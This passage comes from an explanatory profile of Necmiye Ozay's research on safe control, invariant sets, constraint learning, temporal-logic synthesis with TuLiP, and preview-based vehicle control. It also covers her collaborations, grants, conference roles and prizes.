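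An April 2025 summary of the same project reports that Yong and colleagues designed what they describe as one of the first polytopic observers, which estimate a state that sensors measure only in part. Interval observers keep a separate lower and upper bound for every variable, while polytopic observers can also keep bounds on combinations of variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and a sensor shows that their sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An interval observer can't narrow either range, because each variable could still take any value from 0 to 1. A polytope keeps only the diagonal strip that fits the reading, which covers 19 per cent of the square of possible values. That is enough to prove a safety requirement such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2, which the separate intervals can't prove. The summary also reports a faster way to design interval observers, using linear or semidefinite programs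 instead of mixed-integer ones.

Research on preview seems to be the clearest continuation of the Michigan work. Pati and colleagues say they took inspiration from a discrete-time result that preview never shrinks the maximal invariant set, even with delayed inputs. That result closely matches Liu's research. Yong's bounding functions for nonlinear systems also improve on a family that includes "Yang et al. 2019", probably by Liren Yang.

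Yong had already worked on hidden modes and on estimation under attack with Minghui Zhu and Emilio Frazzoli before joining Ozay. Ding and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by the three for the same inattentive, cautious and malicious drivers. Yong therefore seems to have brought the problem to Michigan, where the group used worst-case bounds instead of the 2014 paper's stochastic model.

### Learning limits from demonstrations

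People often respect limits they never state, and a robot can infer some of them from what a demonstrator avoids. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator is trying to minimise a known quantity, such as distance. If a route that was better by that measure was physically possible and the demonstrator didn't take it, that route must break some constraint.

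Suppose the direct route crosses three grid cells, A, B and C, and the demonstrator goes around them. Let z be 1 for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one. The detour shows that

z_A + z_B + z_C ≥ 1

but not which cell is to blame. If other demonstrations pass safely through A and C, then z_A = z_C = 0 and B must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues generate many cheaper routes by random sampling and use an integer program to find a set of unsafe cells that explains all the evidence. A cell is certainly unsafe if no explanation works without it. The logic is the same as in model invalidation, with "cell B is safe" as the hypothesis that the data rule out.

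The method fails if the demonstrator took the long way out of habit, because it then marks free space as unsafe. Chou and colleagues show how to adapt it to imperfect demonstrations. A wrong cost function causes the same mistake, since a driver who prefers smooth roads to short ones will appear to avoid obstacles that don't exist. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), by the same three researchers, allows for an uncertain cost. It also requires only that demonstrations be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. That assumption is easier to satisfy, but it provides little information about routes far from the demonstrator's.

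Missing evidence is more dangerous, because a robot can't learn about a hazard from demonstrations if no route more efficient than the demonstrated ones crosses it. Chou and colleagues' method identifies a guaranteed subset of the unsafe region, so a robot that avoids only this subset can still hit something. To be safe, it would have to avoid every cell not shown to be safe, which might leave it nowhere to go.

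Chou's group at Georgia Tech has continued this work without Ozay. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chiu and Chou study demonstrations by several interacting agents. In a local Nash interaction, no agent can do better by slightly changing its own path while the others keep theirs. An agent may therefore take a detour because of another agent, and the learner has to distinguish such detours from those caused by a constraint.

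### Learning preferences without trading away safety

At Michigan, Ruya Karagulle, Ozay and others study what people prefer among behaviours that are already safe. Their papers include *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which cites Chou's work on learning temporal logic formulas, and *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), which covers robotics and Formula 1. Signal temporal logic gives each behaviour a score, positive if it satisfies the rules and negative if it violates them. When two rules must both hold, the score is the smaller of the two safety margins. The weighted version multiplies each margin by a positive weight that a program can learn from a person's choices. Suppose one drive has margins of 4 and 1 and another has 2 and 2. With equal weights, the second drive scores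 higher. With weights of 0.5 and 3, the first does. A drive with a negative margin has a negative score under any positive weights, so learning can't make a violation acceptable, but the rules still have to be complete. The weights also can't express every taste, since a drive with smaller margins on both rules never scores higher. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (September 2026) is about which rankings weighted formulas can represent.

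### From worst-case to statistical guarantees

Every worst-case guarantee above depends on a bound such as |w| ≤ 0.1. A learned model of a complicated robot may have no known bound. Chou was already working with probabilistic guarantees at Michigan. In a 2021 paper, Chou, Craig Knuth, Ozay and Berenson plan with learned dynamics using Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. Samples alone can't establish such a limit with certainty, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

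Three of the 2026 conference papers that Chou lists use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. Suppose researchers record a model's largest error in each of 99 test runs and take the 95th smallest as the bound. The error in the next run has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within that bound, provided the conditions are the same. Researchers don't have to assume a limit on the noise. But one run in twenty may exceed the bound, and the method doesn't limit by how much. If the bound covers single steps instead of whole runs, and the errors are independent, 64 per cent of 20-step drives would exceed it at least once.

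The assumption that conditions stay the same also fails when a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings. Srinivasan and Chou address this case in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026). A statistical guarantee is weaker than a worst-case guarantee with a correct bound, but probably more useful than one with a guessed bound.

Chou still uses formal proofs. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) verify generative motion planners, which propose routes by sampling from a learned distribution. Local stabilisation means that a feedback controller pulls the robot back towards the planned route. For example, if the distance from the route follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, a robot that starts on the route never strays more than 0.2 from it. Any route at least that far from obstacles is then safe however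 the planner produced it, so the proof doesn't require analysing the planner's neural network. It does again require a bound on w.

In January 2026, Skifstad, Yang and Chou used linear optimal control to steer the behaviour of language models. Their method adjusts a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and relies on the model being approximately linear for small changes.

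## Ozay's role in joint projects, centers and conferences

Ozay developed many of these methods with people outside her group, and some of the collaborations began before she joined Michigan. As a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, she worked with the control theorists Richard Murray and Ufuk Topcu.

### TuLiP and the Caltech group

The main tool from the Caltech work is TuLiP (Temporal Logic Planning), a Python toolbox that computes controllers from temporal logic specifications. As Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues describe in *TuLiP* (2011), it replaces a continuous system with a finite model, then solves the game between controller and environment on that model, under assumptions the user supplies.

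A small example is a robot on a row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The robot has to keep visiting both ends, but an obstacle sometimes occupies cell 3. The specification could read:

□◇(cell 3 clear) → (□◇(robot in 0) ∧ □◇(robot in 5) ∧ □¬(robot and obstacle both in 3))

□◇ means "again and again, forever". Without the assumption on the left, the environment could permanently block cell 3, and no controller could satisfy the specification. With it, the program can find a controller that waits beside the cell until it clears. The 2011 version accepted only specifications of roughly this shape. This restriction keeps the computation time polynomial in the number of states, whereas for unrestricted temporal logic it can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

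TuLiP can also split a large problem into shorter ones, using a method called receding horizon planning. Suppose a road has 30 stretches, each either blocked or clear, which makes about a billion combinations. A controller that plans only three stretches ahead has to handle eight. The planner solves many of these short problems, and the user needs a proof that each one ends in a state from which the next can start.

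Ozay was the third of five authors on the toolbox paper, and she probably joined a project whose central idea already existed. TuLiP's *Bibliography* includes Wongpiromsarn's 2010 Caltech dissertation, which applied formal methods to an autonomous vehicle, and a 2012 article on receding horizon planning by Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray. But Ozay stayed involved, and in 2016, three years after moving to Michigan, she coauthored the tutorial *Control design for hybrid systems with TuLiP* with Filippidis, Dathathri and colleagues.

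The same bibliography includes a 2012 paper by Nilsson, Ozay, Topcu and Murray that applies temporal logic to fuel balancing, so Nilsson and Ozay were working together before the Michigan group existed.

The Caltech team also tried its methods on hardware. In 2013 Ozay, Topcu, Murray and two others presented an aircraft electric power testbed for checking automatically synthesized controllers. A 2014 paper with Berkeley researchers, listed on Ozay's publications page, describes how to design such power systems using contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its neighbours and what it must guarantee in return. Nilsson and Ozay's separate invariant sets, published a year or two later, follow much the same logic.

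### Cruise control and the Automotive Research Center

Ozay and Nilsson worked on the cruise-control project with Paulo Tabuada of the University of California, Los Angeles, Aaron Ames, and two Michigan professors, Jessy Grizzle and Huei Peng. The project produced the 2014 and 2016 papers and the two controllers that the team tested in CarSim. Both papers list the five professors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. The clearest sign of Ozay's part is that Nilsson was first author on both.

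This work was probably part of a larger project, *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*. Its abstract appears on CPS-VO, a website for research into cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls a physical process). The project concerns systems where a delay of a few milliseconds can be catastrophic, such as car safety systems, drones that are landing and two-legged rescue robots. The abstract names no investigators, but Ames and Grizzle are both known for walking robots.

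Tabuada and Ozay continued to work together, and both contributed to the closed-form method for invariant sets by Anevlavis and colleagues. According to the University of Michigan, a Michigan team won a Best New Application Paper Award from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society for lane-keeping and cruise-control software. None of Ozay's listed papers seems to match the award, so it probably belongs to others in the collaboration.

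Much less is known about Ozay's work at Michigan's Automotive Research Center, which studies the modelling and simulation of ground vehicles. The University of Michigan lists her among the center's faculty but names no projects of hers there. The closest candidate for work from the center is a 2020 review of connected and automated road vehicles that she wrote with six colleagues, but nothing links it to the center specifically.

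### The preview project

Ozay led the National Science Foundation project on preview from January 2020 to December 2024. Her partners were Dimitra Panagou at Michigan, Samet Oymak at the University of California, Riverside, and Yong, then at Arizona State. UC Riverside's *Oymak and collaborators received NSF grant on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the total as $1.2 million and the main application as driver assistance.

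The aim was to let a controller use cameras, maps and forecasts while keeping its safety proof. Judging by their papers, Ozay led the work on preview models and controller synthesis, Panagou on cooperation between vehicles, Oymak on learning from data, and Yong on state estimation and the choice between models.

The first aim of CPS-VO's *Data-Driven Modeling and Preview-Based Control for Cyber-Physical System Safety* is to develop preview automata, which are diagrams of the conditions a system may meet, such as a straight road or a curve. Each arrow between two conditions is labeled with how far ahead the controller receives notice of the change.

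In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u + d with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1, such notice raises the safe limit on |x|. Suppose |d| is at most 0.2 in calm weather and 0.4 in gusts. The safe limit is then 0.8 in permanent calm and 0.6 in permanent gusts. If gusts can begin without notice, the controller has to keep |x| within 0.6 even in calm weather. One step of notice raises the calm-weather limit to 0.7, because one calm step is enough to get from 0.7 back to 0.6. Two steps raise it to 0.75, and three to 0.775. The project also covered forecasts that are wrong in known ways, which are closer to what a camera provides.

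Panagou's part led to an experiment with real vehicles. Suppose two cars on crossing roads are both doing 10 m/s, one 50 metres from the crossing and the other 60. They are 78 metres apart, so a barrier function based only on the current distance would not make either car change speed. But if neither accelerates, they will pass within about 7 metres of each other in 5.5 seconds. A future-focused control barrier function uses that predicted distance, so a car can adjust its speed early instead of braking at the crossing. Ozay, Panagou and colleagues report in *Data-Driven Modeling and Preview-Based Control for Cyber-Physical System Safety* that five rovers in Panagou's laboratory crossed a four-way intersection safely with a relaxed version of this method. Each rover computed its own commands.

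With Zhe Du and a fourth author, Oymak and Ozay trained a single transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on data from many different systems. It could then predict the outputs of a new system about as well as a Kalman filter, which is the optimal predictor for a linear system with known dynamics and Gaussian noise. However, the theoretical guarantee is for average error, and safety proofs like those Liu and Yang compute need a bound on the worst error.

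### Joining control theory and machine learning

A larger project had started in 2021, when the US Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to Northeastern, Michigan, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley for "Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI", or CLEVR-AI. It was one of 26 awards that year in a Defense Department programme for research across disciplines, according to the University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* (2021). Mario Sznaier of Northeastern, who had supervised Ozay's doctorate, led the project. Ozay led the work at Michigan, and her group received $900,000, or 12 per cent of the money.

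Sznaier illustrated the problem with the example of the airliner that lost its engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009. In *AI can't land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency* (Ramjug, 2021), Sznaier said that current AI could not have landed it because nobody had trained it to. The team of eight included biologists who study how electric fish sense their surroundings.

Ozay helped reverse-engineer neural networks, work out when learning is a better choice than control, and develop a theory that combines the two. Her example was parallel parking with limited sensors. Halfway through the manoeuvre, the car may need to drive forwards or backwards on the same sensor readings, depending on what it has already done. A feedforward network has no memory and gives the same output for the same readings, so training cannot make it park reliably. Control theory can rule out such a design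 before anyone trains it.

The project's finished work is harder to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023), listed in a bibliography of Ozay's papers, fits the project's question about the limits of learning, but it is unclear whether this grant paid for it.

The announcement also contains Ozay's most direct public remarks on AI. She wanted a "better understanding of where the middle ground is between control and machine learning". She said the team hoped "to use control to make learning and AI more clever" and "to use data to make control and formal methods better". She called CLEVR-AI "an exciting project with important implications for the future of AI". Sznaier spoke more bluntly about safety, saying that people need an AI able to guarantee "that under no conditions will humans be harmed". There is no known public statement by Ozay on the risks of advanced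 AI, meaning systems far more capable than today's.

### Conferences, editing and prizes

Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) is an annual conference on combining control and learning. Ozay was general chair of the seventh, which brought about 300 researchers to Ann Arbor on 4–6 June 2025, according to the University of Michigan's *2025 Year in Review inside ECE* (2025). Panagou and Laura Balzano, another Michigan professor who has written papers with Ozay, were program co-chairs.

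Ozay, Panagou and Balzano already worked together when they ran that year's meeting. A general chair usually picks the organising team and has a say in the budget and the invited speakers. Program chairs oversee the reviewing, so Panagou and Balzano probably had more influence than Ozay over which papers were accepted.

Ozay's editorial work includes a guest editorial for a 2017 journal issue on formal methods in control and an October 2025 foreword to a special issue from the 2024 cyber-physical systems conference ICCPS. Guest editors can choose a special issue's topic, contributors and reviewers. These choices matter more in a small field, where one issue may be outsiders' first introduction to the subject.

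Since 2011, Ozay has published at least 16 papers and poster abstracts at HSCC, the main conference on hybrid systems (systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, as when a heating pump turns on). But there is no clear evidence that she has chaired or helped steer the conference, or held an editorial post in the IEEE Control Systems Society.

The IEEE Control Systems Society gave Ozay its 2021 Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize, which goes each year to one researcher under 40. It cited her for "fundamental contributions to control and identification of hybrid and cyber-physical systems", according to the University of Michigan's *Necmiye Ozay receives IEEE CSS Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize*. Identification means working out a system's model from data, so the prize covers her work with Sznaier as well as her later work on safe controllers.

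The IEEE, the international engineering society, gave the same reason when it made her a Fellow. The University of Michigan dates this honour to 2025, but she belongs to the class of 2026 and is not in the 2025 class list published by the IEEE (2025). In 2026 Michigan's engineering college also gave her the H. Scott Fogler Award for Professional Leadership and Service, apparently without giving a reason beyond the award's name.

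### Signs of influence beyond the group

Grants and prizes are weak evidence that these projects changed how anyone outside them works. Stronger evidence would be former members collaborating without Ozay, outsiders adopting the tools, unconnected researchers building on the methods, or companies putting them into products.

Former members do work together. *Digital Guardians*, an April 2026 paper on the resilience of cyber-physical systems that Chou lists as under review, has Chou, Yong and Panagou among its authors but not Ozay. It has 23 authors, listed almost entirely alphabetically, so it may show little more than that the three belong to the same research community. A 2023 paper on statistical safety guarantees is better evidence because it has only four authors, including Chou and Craig Knuth, who had worked on the same kind of problem with Ozay and Berenson at Michigan. Knuth is now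 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Chou has also organised workshops on safe robot learning at several major conferences, and was lead organiser of one in 2023.

Among the tools, TuLiP has the longest public history. Anyone can install it, and Murray's group taught it in short courses in 2012 and 2020, according to Caltech's *EECI 2012* (2012) and *EECI 2020* (2020). By 2020 the exercises included a left turn in traffic. Eight years is a long time for research software to stay in use, but the teachers came from the group that built it. Ozay's group has also published the code for its corner-case tests, though there is no sign of who uses it.

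For unconnected researchers, the evidence is mostly citations, such as those by Saoud and Arcak.

The University of Michigan wrote in 2021 that Ozay's research had "become part of real-life systems". It named United Technologies Aerospace Systems, Toyota Research Institute and Ford as partners, but did not name a product. An earlier headline said her NASA-funded work would fly on future space missions. Some joint research dealt with real engineering problems, such as a 2017 paper by Yang, Ozay and three others on keeping a fuel cell at the right temperature. Work like this could well have reached a vehicle, but no public evidence shows that a car or aircraft in service runs a controller the group synthesized.
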